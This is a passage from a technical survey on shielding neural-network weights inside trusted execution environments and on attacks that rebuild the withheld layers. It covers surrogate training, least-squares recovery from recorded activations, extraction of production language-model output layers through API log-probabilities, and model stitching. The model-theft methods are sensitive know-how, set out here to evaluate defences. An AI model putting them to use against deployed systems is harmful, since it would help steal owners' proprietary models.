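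The whole-layer designs therefore failed again, but by a smaller margin. If the 28.5% means percentage points, the exposed layers gave the attacker about half the 54-point advantage that the same two designs allowed in the original experiments. If it is a proportion, the advantage was smaller still. This is partly because the victim networks were less accurate, so the attacker had less to gain. Sun and colleagues' ResNet18 classified 61% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 80% in the original study, and none of their networks exceeded 55% on Tiny-ImageNet.

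The three groups all tested the older designs to promote one of their own, so each had some incentive to choose conditions that made the older ones look bad.

### Language models with whole layers hidden

Li, Xie and colleagues adapted the same designs to transformers. Their version of DarkneTZ hides the last transformer layer and everything after it, including the output matrix. Their version of Serdab appears to hide one layer at the start, judging by the computation inside the TEE. SOTER again hides a random 20% of the layers. The attacker copies the exposed weights, adds new layers where weights are missing, and trains the whole model on correctly labelled examples amounting to less than 1% of the training data.

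On average, the attacker's relative accuracy was 1.73 against DarkneTZ, 1.81 against Serdab and 1.73 against SOTER, with 2.50 for full exposure. These numbers are not comparable with the much higher ones for image classifiers because the two sets appear to have been averaged differently. Zhang and colleagues calculated a ratio for each test and averaged the ratios. The figures from Li, Xie and colleagues match the attacker's average score divided by the outsider's average score, which gives little weight to tests where the outsider scored close to zero.

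The individual results are more informative, and they depend strongly on the task. Three smaller models (RoBERTa, BART and GPT-2) took three classification tests, in which the model only has to pick a category. There the attacker closed an average of 86% of the gap against DarkneTZ, 61% against Serdab and 54% against SOTER. Two larger models, LLaMA2-7B and ChatGLM-6B, took tests that required them to write an answer, and the averages fell to 28%, 30% and 28%. These are the scores for LLaMA2-7B:

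| Test | Outsider | Last layer hidden | First layer hidden | 20% of layers hidden | Every layer exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 1.04% | 3.15% | 15.92% | 12.60% | 42.68% |
| Spider (database queries) | 3.15% | 5.83% | 8.91% | 6.47% | 35.81% |
| PubMedQA (medical questions) | 0.00% | 17.00% | 13.50% | 14.00% | 71.00% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 4.51% | 26.34% | 45.01% | 25.91% | 68.34% |

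On GSM8k, an attacker missing the last layer and the output matrix, about 5% of the model's parameters, closed 5% of the gap. If realistic attackers did no better, withholding a small part of a language model would be a good defence, at least for tasks that need long answers.

There are several reasons to doubt that it would hold. GSM8k has about 7,500 training problems, so 1% of them is at most 75 worked solutions, which is very little data for learning a transformer layer and an output matrix with a row for each of 32,000 tokens. An attacker who can query the victim could collect many more.

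The attacker also seems not to have used the public LLaMA2-7B weights, even though the victim was a version of that model adapted to each task. An attacker would naturally replace the missing layers with the original LLaMA2-7B layers, as Zhang and colleagues did with public image models. But the description of the attack mentions only the victim's architecture, and the outsider's scores suggest that the starting weights were random. PubMedQA questions call for "yes", "no" or "maybe", so a model that guessed would get some of them right. The outsider's score of zero suggests that its model was not producing usable answers at all. That would be strange for a model that started as LLaMA2-7B. Using the public weights would raise both the outsider's score and the attacker's, so it is hard to say how the difference between them would change.

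Task and model size also don't fully explain how the results vary. With the last layer of ChatGLM-6B hidden, the attacker reached 28.24% on GSM8k out of a possible 34.91%. This closed 79% of the gap, compared with 5% for the attack on LLaMA2-7B. On reading comprehension, the attack closed more of the gap for LLaMA2-7B (34%) than for ChatGLM-6B (12%). Li, Xie and colleagues report the best run for each setting, but not how much the runs differed.

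Tests from 2025 and 2026 do little to settle the matter, because designers of protection for language models have largely stopped hiding whole layers. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design that puts all the LoRA adapters in the TEE. These are small sets of weights that the owner trains on private data and adds to a base model. If the base model is public and unchanged, an attacker learns nothing new from the exposed weights. However, the constant traffic between GPU and TEE makes the design slow. Other designs scramble the exposed weights, as ShadowNet did. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) reports an attack that recovers the hidden structure of many of these schemes and uses it to build high-fidelity surrogates.

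## How much of a network must be hidden

The designs described so far hide only a small part of the network. Zhang and colleagues tried hiding more and found that, in most cases, the attacker kept an advantage until the TEE contained the entire network. Their result applies only to four simple ways of choosing what to hide. Later designs need much less room in the TEE because the owner either trains the private part separately or picks the hidden weights more carefully.

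### The cheapest split that works

Zhang and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Let C be one way of splitting the network:

minimise Cost(C), subject to |Attack(C) − Attack(black box)| < Δ

Cost(C) is the share of the network's multiplications and additions that run inside the TEE under split C. Attack(C) is the surrogate's accuracy against that split, and Δ is the advantage over a black-box attacker that the owner will tolerate. The researchers then hid more and more of each network, repeated the attack at every step, and recorded the smallest hidden share that reduced the attacker to the black-box level. ShadowNet's hidden share can't be adjusted, so the test covered the other four families.

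| What the TEE hides | Average share of computation needed | Lowest share | Cases needing 100% (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers from the output end | 82% | 37% | 8 |
| Layers from the input end | 95% | 39% | 11 |
| Largest weights | 91% | 61% | 6 |
| Random layers | 95% | 61% | 10 |

In 35 of the 48 cases, only hiding the whole network was enough. Any advantage above Δ counts as a failure, so the last exposed layer may have revealed little. The steps were also coarse. For random layers, the last two settings were 90% and 100%, so the true minimum could be somewhat lower.

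The shares vary in ways that an owner could not easily predict. When hiding started from the output end of AlexNet, 100% had to be hidden for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 39% for STL-10 and UTKFace. The STL-10 result is surprising because that dataset is much like CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an owner would have to run the attack on each combination of network and dataset to find the right setting. They do not explain why seven of the eight shares below 75% are for UTKFace.

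The longer 2024 version of the study, by Li and colleagues, adds two networks and reports similar averages of 83%, 94%, 82% and 97%. The figure for the largest weights fell partly because ResNet34 needed only 20% hidden on CIFAR-10 and 5% on UTKFace. The earlier attack on Magnitude had failed in these same two settings for no clear reason, so they are weak evidence that hiding so little is enough.

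The share of the network that must be hidden also depends on what the owner wants to keep secret. Hiding an average of 17% of the network, starting from the output end, was enough to stop an attacker from working out which records were in the training data.

None of these shares is a withheld fraction, because they count computation instead of parameters. In a convolutional network the two can differ enormously. A convolutional layer has about k² × c_in × c_out weights, where k is the filter width and the other terms are the numbers of input and output channels. It applies those weights at every position in the image, so its computation is proportional to

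k² × c_in × c_out × height × width

Early layers in a convolutional network have few weights but process large images, so they account for a larger share of the computation than of the parameters. ResNet18 on UTKFace needed 37% of its computation hidden when hiding started from the output end, and 39% when it started from the input end. Going by the standard layout, these shares correspond to the last three and the first three of the network's eight residual blocks. The last three blocks and the classifier contain about 86% of the parameters, while the first three and the opening convolution contain about 3%. The shares of computation and parameters are much closer in a transformer like Llama 3.1 8B, where all the layers are the same size and every token passes through each of them.

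### Does every exposed layer leak?

Zhang and colleagues blame the order in which owners do things. An owner usually fine-tunes a public model on private data and only then decides what to hide. Their argument has three steps:

1. Fine-tuning changes the weights in every layer.
2. A layer that private data has changed contains private information.
3. Any such layer therefore leaks private information if it is left outside the TEE.

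The first step is true of the networks they tested, but an owner can choose to freeze some layers. eNNclave, an earlier design, hides only the last layer and keeps public weights in all the others. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell by an average of 34%. Accuracy evidently depended heavily on adapting the earlier layers, at least on these tasks.

The second step is less certain, because a weight can depend on private data without being useful to an attacker. To be useful, a change to a weight must affect the network's answers, and the attacker must be unable to learn it from a few queries. Many changes probably fail one of these tests. The attack on ShadowNet worked because most filters were still close to their public versions, and the attack on Serdab recovered nearly all of the victim's accuracy by replacing the hidden early layers with public ones.

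Sun and colleagues analyse networks by tensor, the block of weights that belongs to one operation. They cite earlier findings that a network loses almost nothing when some of its tensors are reset or randomised. Even a tensor that matters may not be worth hiding if the public model's version does the same job. In their ResNet18 for CIFAR-100, the first convolution responded to much the same parts of an image as the public model's did, whereas a convolution in the third stage responded to quite different parts. A small numerical change therefore doesn't reliably indicate that a layer is safe to expose, although some changes don't matter.

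The third step conflicts with the measurements if "leaks" means that the attacker measurably benefits. In 13 of the 48 cases, Zhang and colleagues could expose part of a fully fine-tuned network without giving their attacker an advantage. Sun and colleagues exposed about 92% of the weights of their ResNet18, and their attacker stayed close to the black-box baseline. A better attack might extract something from those weights, so never exposing weights trained on private data is still a sensible rule for a cautious owner.

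### Training the private part separately

TEESlice, the replacement that Zhang and colleagues propose, follows that rule by splitting the network before training it:

1. Take a public pre-trained network as the backbone and leave its weights unchanged. The experiments used ResNet18.
2. Add small layers, called slices, that link nearby layers of the backbone. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it is paired with.
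3. Multiply each slice's output by a trainable number α, and train the slices and the α values together on the private data.
4. Remove the slices with the smallest α, retrain, and repeat as long as accuracy stays above 99% of the original model's.

The slices run in the TEE along with the non-linear steps, and the GPU does the backbone's heavy matrix multiplication. This means that activations constantly pass between the two, and an attacker who saw them could use them to reconstruct the slices. The TEE therefore adds a random mask r to each activation h before sending it out. A backbone layer g is linear, so the TEE can remove the mask's effect afterwards:

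g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h)

Suppose the weight is 3, the activation 5 and the mask 11. The GPU receives 16 and returns 48, and the TEE subtracts 33 (3 × 11) to get 15. The real system works modulo a large prime, so the activation cannot be inferred from the masked value. Each mask can be used only once, and the owner or the TEE must calculate g(r) in advance, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is a storage or communication burden.

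On average, the slices took up 4.95% of the computation, ranging from 0.34% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 to 12.48% for AlexNet on both CIFAR sets. These figures seem to exclude the non-linear steps, which typically account for another 1.5%. The attacker's accuracy averaged 1.23 times the black-box baseline. The same results imply that the attacker closed about 7% of the gap to full exposure, compared with 79–90% against the five older designs.

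The attacker's individual scores varied widely, from 5 percentage points below the outsider's to 16 points above. If Δ were one point, TEESlice would fail in eight of the 12 cases, even though it exposes no privately trained weights. Some of the difference between attacker and outsider probably comes from the attacker's starting network, which was built on ResNet18 regardless of the victim's architecture. Random variation between training runs may account for some of the rest. It would also affect the tests of the older designs, so a few of the 100% results could be due to chance.

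Zhang and colleagues compared TEESlice with a fully shielded network at 50 to 30,000 queries and found no significant difference on CIFAR-100 (p = 0.81). This test cannot prove that the two defences are equally strong, but one would expect them to be, because all the weights TEESlice exposes are already public. The result indicates only that TEESlice is about as good as hiding everything, not how well either defence holds up at 30,000 queries.

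TEESlice ran 18 times faster on average than a fully shielded network and processed at least 41 images a second in every test, above the 30 needed for real-time use. VGG16 raised the average by running about 40 times faster, while AlexNet and ResNet18 ran seven or eight times faster. TEESlice was still 1.4 to 12 times slower than an unprotected GPU. The GPU accounted for only 3% of the running time, while moving data between it and the TEE took 36%. The share of computation in the TEE therefore doesn't predict speed well when a design moves data into and out of the TEE many times. The problem is worse on very small devices. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) notes that finely divided networks stall there at each transfer.

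Accuracy fell by an average of 0.34% relative to the original model's. That average excludes AlexNet, whose accuracy improved because its replacement was built on a stronger backbone. ResNet18 lost more on CIFAR-100, falling from 79.94% to 76.79%, and ResNet34 fell from 81.00% to 76.53% in the longer study. Both missed the target of staying within 1% of the original.

Transformers need a further change, because attention multiplies two activations together, and both depend on the input. If the masks are r and s, the GPU computes

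(q + r)(k + s) = qk + qs + rk + rs

The TEE can prepare only rs in advance, and calculating qs and rk takes as much work as the original product. Li and colleagues therefore train the network to replace some of its attention steps with a linear version that works with the mask. They use LoRA adapters as the slices and report that these take up 0.089% of the computation. They describe this as protection for large language models, but they tested it on vision transformers, which classify images. The evidence on language is a small test of TEESlice on BART with three classification tasks, where the attacker averaged 55.5%, the outsider 56.1% and an attacker with every weight 81.5%.

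### When the pre-trained weights are the secret

TEESlice works only if a suitable public backbone exists. A company that adapts Llama 3.1 8B to legal work can expose the public weights and hide only the slices it trained on its own documents.

The 4.95% figure doesn't show how much of a language model trained from scratch a vendor would have to withhold. Suppose a developer has spent $100 million pre-training a model, and most of the value is in the pre-trained weights. If the developer uses them as the backbone, the attacker gets them, and the slices protect only what the developer added afterwards. If the developer uses someone else's public model as the backbone instead, the expensive weights stay secret but go unused. Hiding some of the expensive weights again raises the original question of which layers an attacker can replace.

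### Choosing what to hide after training

TEESlice also requires the owner to train a new network. TensorShield, the design by Sun and colleagues, starts from one that the owner has already fine-tuned in the usual way. It gives each tensor a score:

criticality = average contribution to reducing the training loss × (1 − similarity to the public model)

The similarity term compares heat maps that show which parts of an image influence the network's decision. A tensor scores highly if it matters to the task and now responds to different features from its public counterpart. Dividing by the number of weights prevents large tensors from dominating.

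The owner hides the highest-scoring tensors and simulates the attack, training the surrogate for at most 20 rounds instead of the usual 100 to save time. If the surrogate learns as slowly as one built with every tensor hidden, the owner reduces the protected portion of each tensor until the attacker's accuracy is about one percentage point above the black-box baseline.

TensorShield needed to hide only about 8% of the weights to keep the attacker near the black-box baseline with ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. Hiding four layers at the output end of the same network covered over 85% of the parameters and still failed. In earlier tests by Zhang and colleagues on the same network and dataset, each of the four methods had to shield at least 95% of the computation. The studies used different victim models and tolerances, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the earlier minimums were high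 in large part because the methods chose what to hide crudely. On a phone-class board, TensorShield ran about four times faster than a fully shielded network.

The result depends on the simulated attack, which uses few queries and trains only on labels. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield passes activations between the TEE and the GPU without masking them. An attacker who recorded a hidden tensor's inputs and outputs might be able to solve for its weights directly, but the simulation doesn't include this attack. For bigger images, the system also moves some critical tensors to the GPU in scrambled form, so the protection is then no stronger than the scrambling. Sun and colleagues leave language models to future work.

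According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, SecureQNN estimates the sensitivity of each layer in a trained network separately. Scores for single layers can mislead, because an attacker may be able to replace either of two layers alone but not both together.

*SLIP* (2024), a design for language models, splits every weight matrix instead of choosing which layers to hide. It uses singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple components in order of size. The owner keeps the largest few and gives the rest to the untrusted machine. For example, keeping 40 components of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix means hiding about 328,000 numbers, about 2% as many as the matrix contains.

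This example hides less than it appears to because the components are at right angles to one another. If the original matrix has full rank, an attacker can use the exposed remainder to work out which 40 directions are missing on each side. That leaves only a 40 × 40 block, or 1,600 numbers, unknown. *SLIP* leaves the search for the best division to future work.

### Tests and guarantees

None of the methods that choose which weights to hide in an already trained network has a proof that the exposed part is useless to an attacker. Li and colleagues say that designs based on experiments and rules of thumb have no theoretical guarantee, and that a stronger future attacker may recover more.

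Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) define such a guarantee in *SLIP-SEC*. They call a split safe if, for every efficient attacker who has the exposed part and can query the model, some efficient attacker who can only query it does about equally well. This resembles the condition with Δ, but it covers every efficient attack instead of only the one in the experiment. They prove that their masked exchange between the two machines reveals nothing beyond the exposed part, the input and the output, provided that the untrusted machine follows the protocol. Their proof that this protects the model assumes that the split is safe, and they describe their use of singular value decomposition as a heuristic.

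Even a proof of safety in this sense might not satisfy an owner. An attack is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some power of the number of parameters. An attack that takes a day and one that takes three years can both qualify, so a split could count as safe and still reduce the computing needed for theft a thousandfold. Jain and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could instead compare the attacker's computing with the computing needed to retrain the network, which is close to what the excludability ratio does.

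TEESlice comes closest to a guarantee, because its exposed weights never depended on the private data. An outsider could download the same backbone, so an attacker learns nothing new from those weights, whatever the method. However, the private data determines which slices survive pruning, and an attacker may be able to see where those slices are. The argument also relies on the TEE being secure and on the owner never reusing a mask.

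## Reconstructing missing layers from the activations on either side

Most of the attackers described so far learned from the victim's final answers. An attacker who can record the vectors going into and out of the withheld layers has a simpler job, because each recorded pair shows what output the replacement must produce for a given input. If the withheld part is linear, the attacker can recover it exactly with ordinary algebra. The attacker can usually only approximate transformer layers, and the errors pass through every later layer.

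### Fitting a replacement to recorded pairs

Let x now stand for a vector that enters the withheld layers and y for the vector that comes out. Given N such pairs, the attacker chooses the replacement ŵ with the smallest average squared error:

minimise (1/N) × Σ ‖ŵ(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

Suppose the withheld part is a single linear step with two inputs and one output, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the attacker records two pairs:

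- (1, 1) → 5
- (1, 2) → 8

Subtracting the first from the second gives w₂ = 3, so w₁ = 2. Real records contain rounding errors, so an attacker would collect extra pairs and let the errors partly cancel. Say the third pair is (2, 1) → 7.11, where the exact answer is 7. No choice of weights now fits all three pairs. The least-squares choice solves

6w₁ + 5w₂ = 27.22
5w₁ + 6w₂ = 28.11

which gives w₁ = 2.07 and w₂ = 2.96.

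The method fails if the inputs do not vary enough. For example, the attacker learns only that w₁ + w₂ = 5 from the pairs (1, 1) → 5 and (2, 2) → 10. The recorded inputs must span the whole input space, so the matrix with the inputs as its columns must have full row rank. A linear layer of width n with a bias needs at least n + 1 pairs, so a layer of width 4,096 needs at least 4,097, which is about five prompts of 1,000 tokens each.

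Failing the rank condition may do no harm in practice, because the replacement doesn't need to handle vectors in a given direction if the victim never produces them. For example, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports that the final vectors in GPT-2 Small have 768 entries but effectively only 757 dimensions.

### How much each token reveals

The table compares three attackers on Llama 3.1 8B, all of whom can compute what enters the gap.

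| What else the attacker sees | Information per token |
|---|---|
| The vector leaving the gap | 4,096 numbers, taken directly from the withheld layers |
| All the output scores | About 4,096 independent numbers, taken from the end of the model |
| Only the chosen token | One of 128,256 tokens, or at most 17 bits |

Four withheld layers have 872.4 million parameters, and an attacker needs at least as many equations as unknowns to determine them. By a rough count, that takes at least 213,000 tokens with both boundary activations. With only labels, specifying the parameters at 16 bits each takes over 800 million tokens. These are minimums for recovering the exact weights, which a working copy doesn't require. Real attacks also get far less than the maximum information from each token, because activations are correlated and most tokens in a text are easy to predict.

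Full output scores contain about as many independent numbers as the boundary activations, but they are harder to use. An attacker who has the output matrix can recover the final vector from the scores. But if the withheld layers are in the middle of the network, the attacker still has to train ŵ through h₂, where attention makes the scores at one position depend on the withheld layers' outputs at that position and every earlier one.

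Labels alone can be enough for exact recovery if the attacker controls the layer's input. *SEEK* (2022) attacks secure inference protocols in which the attacker can add shifts to the activations. To recover the last linear layer, the attacker first shifts its input to zero, which leaves only the biases, then raises one category's score until the label changes. At that point the top two scores are equal, so the shift equals the difference between their biases. Repeating this with a single non-zero input gives the difference between two weights. With binary search, finding each difference to 16 bits of precision takes about 16 queries.

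### Solving for the last layer exactly

In the clearest case of exact recovery, the attacker holds a public model and the only private layer is a linear one at the end. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, attacked text classifiers built this way on BERT, a public language model. The classifier computes a vector g(x) from the text x, then uses it to compute a vector of category scores, z = A·g(x) + b. The attacker runs the public model to get g(x) for each query, so only A and b are unknown.

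The service returns log-probabilities p instead of scores. Turning scores into probabilities subtracts the same amount from every score, and this amount cancels when the attacker compares two categories:

pᵢ − p₁ = zᵢ − z₁ = (aᵢ − a₁)·g(x) + (bᵢ − b₁)

Here aᵢ is row i of A. The attacker sets a₁ and b₁ to zero and solves for the other rows by least squares. The result differs from the original weights but always gives the same probabilities.

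When the owner had left BERT's own weights unchanged, the copy agreed with the victim on every test input. On SST-2, a film-review task, this took 769 queries for a BERT of width 768 and 513 for one of width 512. The theoretical minimum is one more than the width, so the attack used no extra queries. On MNLI, which has three categories, the number of queries was about twice the width. Ordinary sentences worked as queries, so the owner would have had trouble telling the attack from normal use.

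However, few owners would deploy those victims. The larger one was right on 75% of SST-2 sentences and 43% of MNLI examples, where random guessing would be right on 33%. Fine-tuning all of BERT raised these scores to 91% and 83%, but the public model then no longer gave the attacker the right vectors, and agreement fell to 83% on SST-2 and 44% on MNLI.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues then tried a hybrid attack. They trained a copy of the whole victim on its probabilities, used that copy's vectors in place of g(x), and solved for the last layer again with the same queries. The accuracy of this solution depends on how well the copy's vectors estimate the layer's true inputs. With query budgets of 10% of the training set, solving for the layer again matched or improved the copy's accuracy in 17 of 18 cases, usually by less than a percentage point and by three at most. With only one or two thousand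 queries, it usually lowered the copy's accuracy.

A completion attacker can avoid this problem. Against DarkneTZ, for example, the attacker holds the fine-tuned layers and can compute exactly the 512 numbers that enter ResNet18's missing last layer. If the service returned precise probabilities, 513 suitable images would determine that layer completely. With only labels for a similar number of images, Zhang and colleagues' attacker was about ten points below the victim on CIFAR-100. This kind of design must therefore keep the probabilities secret as well as the layer. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expect that rounding the probabilities or adding noise would also help, but they did not test either.

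Freezing the exact layers an attacker holds can produce a less accurate surrogate than leaving every layer trainable. *Gecko* (2026) tests a private-inference design in which most of an image classifier is a public encoder. The attacker sent 6,400 images and trained a surrogate on the returned probabilities. The victim's accuracy was 95.5%. The surrogate reached 85.7% when all of it was fine-tuned, 83.4% when the public backbone was frozen, and 55.8% when the victim's exact projection layer was frozen as well. Perhaps the projection's output is harder to learn from, and a fully trainable surrogate can work around it. An attacker can try all three and keep the best, so having the exact layer does not make the attack worse.

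*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* solves a harder version of the last-layer problem, in which the attacker does not know the layer's inputs. Let Q be a matrix of score vectors from many prompts. Then Q = WH, where W is the output matrix and H contains the unknown inputs. Singular value decomposition of Q gives W multiplied by some unknown square matrix G. After allowing for G, the recovered matrix for LLaMA 65B had a typical error of 0.00005 per entry, compared with 0.02 for random weights. A completion attacker who holds all the earlier layers can compute H and solve for W directly, without the unknown factor G.

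Commercial services did not return all the scores, but some returned log-probabilities for the top few tokens and let users add a bias to chosen tokens. An attacker could reconstruct the full score vector by using the bias to push different tokens into the top few. Recovering the output matrices of OpenAI's ada and babbage models cost less than $20, and the researchers estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost under $2,000.

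This attack is now mainly of historical interest. According to the blog post for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the researchers warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its service after the 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited how users can combine log-probabilities with token biases, which makes the attack much more expensive but not impossible. The method also cannot recover the next layer down, because a single non-linear step is enough to block it.

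### What changes for a transformer layer

The feed-forward block in models like Llama has two branches, and the block multiplies their results together:

y = W_o(σ(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x))

W_g computes a gate for each hidden unit, W_u computes a value, σ is a smooth non-linear function, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Least squares cannot solve for the weights in one step, so an attacker would normally train a replacement by gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find the original function.

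Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, found a more direct method for an attacker who can feed any vector into the block and read the result:

1. Query many closely spaced points to measure how the output curves. Each hidden unit contributes a term to the curvature that depends on the direction of its gate weights, so a search can find candidate directions.
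2. Query x and −x, and take half the difference between the outputs. For these gate functions, the result does not depend on which way along its line each gate points. By varying the size of x, the attacker can estimate the length of each gate vector and the combined effect of its value and output weights.
3. Take half the sum of the same two outputs. This depends linearly on the missing signs, so least squares can find them.
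4. Refine the directions against the recorded curvature.

Shi and Fu tested the method on six feed-forward blocks from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. With 64-bit arithmetic, the median error was below 0.001% for every block. They recovered all 1,024 inputs but only 128 of the 1,024 outputs. For three of the blocks, the full procedure took about 28 million queries per block.

The attack depends heavily on numerical precision. Deployed models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, which blurs the small differences the attack measures. In a smaller test that ran the block in a common 16-bit format, the median error was 4.6%, and only 2.2% of the recovered weights matched exactly. Most gate directions were close to the originals, but the worst match was almost unrelated to its target. Each configuration ran only once, so it is hard to tell how typical these figures are.

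Shi and Fu stress that an ordinary language-model service does not offer the access their method needs. Some completion attackers might have it, such as a customer whose interface accepts and returns activations, or someone who controls the hosts on both sides of a stage in a sharded network. Even they would have to work on a complete layer rather than an isolated block. A typical layer rescales its vector to a standard size before the feed-forward step, which would largely remove the size differences between the attacker's probes. Nobody has yet shown that the method works through this rescaling or through attention.

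The attacker must also record whole sequences in order, instead of separate tokens, because attention in the withheld layers moves information between tokens. A replacement that processes each token separately cannot reproduce that transfer.

Transformer layers have weight symmetries similar to those in ReLU networks. Doubling a unit's row in W_u and halving its column in W_o leaves the output unchanged. In attention, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the value and output projections also leaves the output unchanged. Low error on new activations is therefore better evidence of a successful reconstruction than similar weights. Some owners use this kind of transformation as a defence by shuffling the activations at the boundary.

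### Replacing several layers with a small network

Research on compressing language models offers a practical version of the regression attack. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) removes a run of consecutive layers and trains one small network to replace them. In tests, it removed 25% of Llama 2 7B and 13B and trained the replacement, either a feed-forward network or one transformer layer, on 30,000 text samples. Training a replacement gave better performance and took less memory than repairing the pruned model with LoRA adapters.

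Regression is only the first stage in later versions of the method. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) applies the method to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. It uses 80% of the training budget to match the activations and the remaining 20% to train the replacement to predict text in the assembled model.

The simplest replacement is a single matrix. *From Layers to Submodules* (2026) uses one such method, ReplaceMe, as a baseline. ReplaceMe fits one linear map from the activations entering a block of layers to those leaving it, then merges the map into the neighbouring weights. For a width of 4,096, the map has 16.8 million entries, about 2% of the parameters in four layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A completion attacker could fit the map by least squares, as in the two-weight example.

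The compression results probably make the attack look easier than it is. Someone compressing a model chooses which layers to remove, and these methods select a run of layers that changes its input very little. An owner trying to prevent theft would withhold different layers. The person compressing the model also has the original weights. In the Llama 2 tests, the replacement transformer layer started as a copy of the first removed layer, which a completion attacker does not have. The attacker could instead start from a neighbouring layer they hold or from a public base model.

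### When small errors add up

Squared error weights all directions equally, but later layers amplify some directions more than others. Suppose one replacement's output is off by (0.1, 0) and another's by (0, 0.1), so both have a squared error of 0.01. If the next layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, the first error grows to 1 and the second shrinks to 0.01. An attacker who trains only on the boundary activations cannot tell which of these errors matters.

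In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) replaced all 28 feed-forward blocks in Qwen3-0.6B with networks of a different design. They first trained each replacement separately by regression, then trained all 28 together to match the original model's output scores. The table shows the damage, measured by perplexity on the two kinds of text (lower is better) and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

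| | Web text | WikiText | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.9 | 21.5 | 40.3% |
| After regression | 21.8 | 182 | 31.1% |
| After regression and score matching | 14.9 | 23.4 | 36.8% |

Each replacement block introduced only a small error. In a shorter test on a middle block, the typical error was about 2% of the length of the output vector. But each replacement had learned from the original model's activations, and in the assembled model its inputs contained the errors of the blocks before it. Performance fell much more on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, than on web text similar to the training data.

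Adding 10,000 steps of training on the output scores increased the total computation by less than a tenth and cut the WikiText perplexity from 182 to 26.9. After 300,000 steps, the perplexity was 21.5, the same as the original model's.

The regression stage should be easier when the attacker has only one gap to fill. The layers before the gap are the victim's originals, so the replacement always receives exact inputs, and its errors affect only the layers after it.

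A model's perplexity can recover even when it still lacks knowledge it had before. When Sakamoto and colleagues treated the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 in the same way, perplexity on web text rose only from 8.57 to 9.06, but the MMLU score fell from 73.0% to 58.1%. They attribute this partly to using text unlike Qwen's own training data and partly to giving the larger model no more training on output scores than the smaller one. An attacker would probably face both problems.

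### Rebuilding a locked model

Sakamoto and colleagues were designing a defence called a locked model, which can be published for anyone to run but takes a lot of memory or computation to fine-tune. Each replacement in Qwen3-0.6B is a stack of 141 very thin layers with about as many parameters in total as the original block. Specialised software can run the stack fairly efficiently, but training has to store or recompute the intermediate results of every layer.

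The attacker of a locked model has a complete working copy and wants to turn the thin stacks back into ordinary feed-forward blocks, which take little compute to fine-tune. The attacker can record the activations on both sides of every block for as many inputs as they like, which is ideal for regression. A completion attacker would have to get each pair of activations from the victim. But the attacker of a locked model has to rebuild far more than in most completion attacks, because the 28 stacks contain about 44% of the model's parameters and the new blocks start from random weights.

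Sakamoto and colleagues ran this attack with the same two stages, copying all the other weights from the locked model. They tried up to 500,000 steps of regression and up to 300,000 steps of matching output scores. Of the combinations that reached the best range of perplexities, the one that needed the least computation used 50,000 steps of regression and 300,000 of matching. It took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.3 × 10¹⁸ to lock the model. The attack therefore took about 50 times as much computation as one ordinary fine-tuning run, so it makes sense only for someone who plans to reuse or share the result.

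Based on the published compute per step, regression accounted for only about 4% of the attacker's computation. The attacker could always get an equally good model with less computation by doing less regression and more score matching than by running regression for longer. Even with perfect access to the activations, most of the computation went into making the blocks work together.

One possible reason is that the regression targets had changed. Sakamoto and colleagues trained the stacks together, so each could learn to compensate for errors in the others and may no longer have computed quite what the original block did. An ordinary block might not be able to copy such a stack exactly. Unaltered withheld layers do not pose this problem, since a replacement with the same architecture can always match them in principle.

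Sakamoto and colleagues call the 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a lower bound because perplexity was still falling at the largest budget. The bound applies to finishing the reconstruction with their method, and a better method could need less computation. They put the figure at about a fifth of the computation for an efficient pre-training run at this model size. Developers often train small models for much longer than that, so the attack could take a considerably smaller fraction of the computation used in the original training.

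The attacker's choice of text also affected the result. The main experiment used the same collection of web text that the researchers had used to lock the model, which a real attacker might not have. In a separate test, they skipped regression and used 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations to match output scores. Perplexity was 15.20 with the original collection, 15.70 with a cleaned public collection called C4, and 16.05 with the raw version of C4.

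## Joining layers taken from different models

The replacement layers in the last section were trained on recorded activations to reproduce the missing layers' outputs, often starting from random weights. An attacker might avoid much of that training by using layers that someone else has already trained. Most of the evidence on this comes from model stitching, in which researchers feed the output of one network's early layers through a small trained connection into the late layers of another. The stitching experiments described here were done to compare networks or run them with less compute, and none was an attack.

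### How stitching works

Suppose network B supplies the early layers and network A the late ones. Let r(x) be the vector that B's early layers produce from input x, and let s be the connection. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measure how well the two fit together:

stitched loss = minimum over s of Loss(A_late(s(r(x))))

stitching penalty = stitched loss − loss of A on its own

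Both networks stay frozen, so only s changes during training. A negative penalty means that A's later layers perform better with B's early layers than with A's own.

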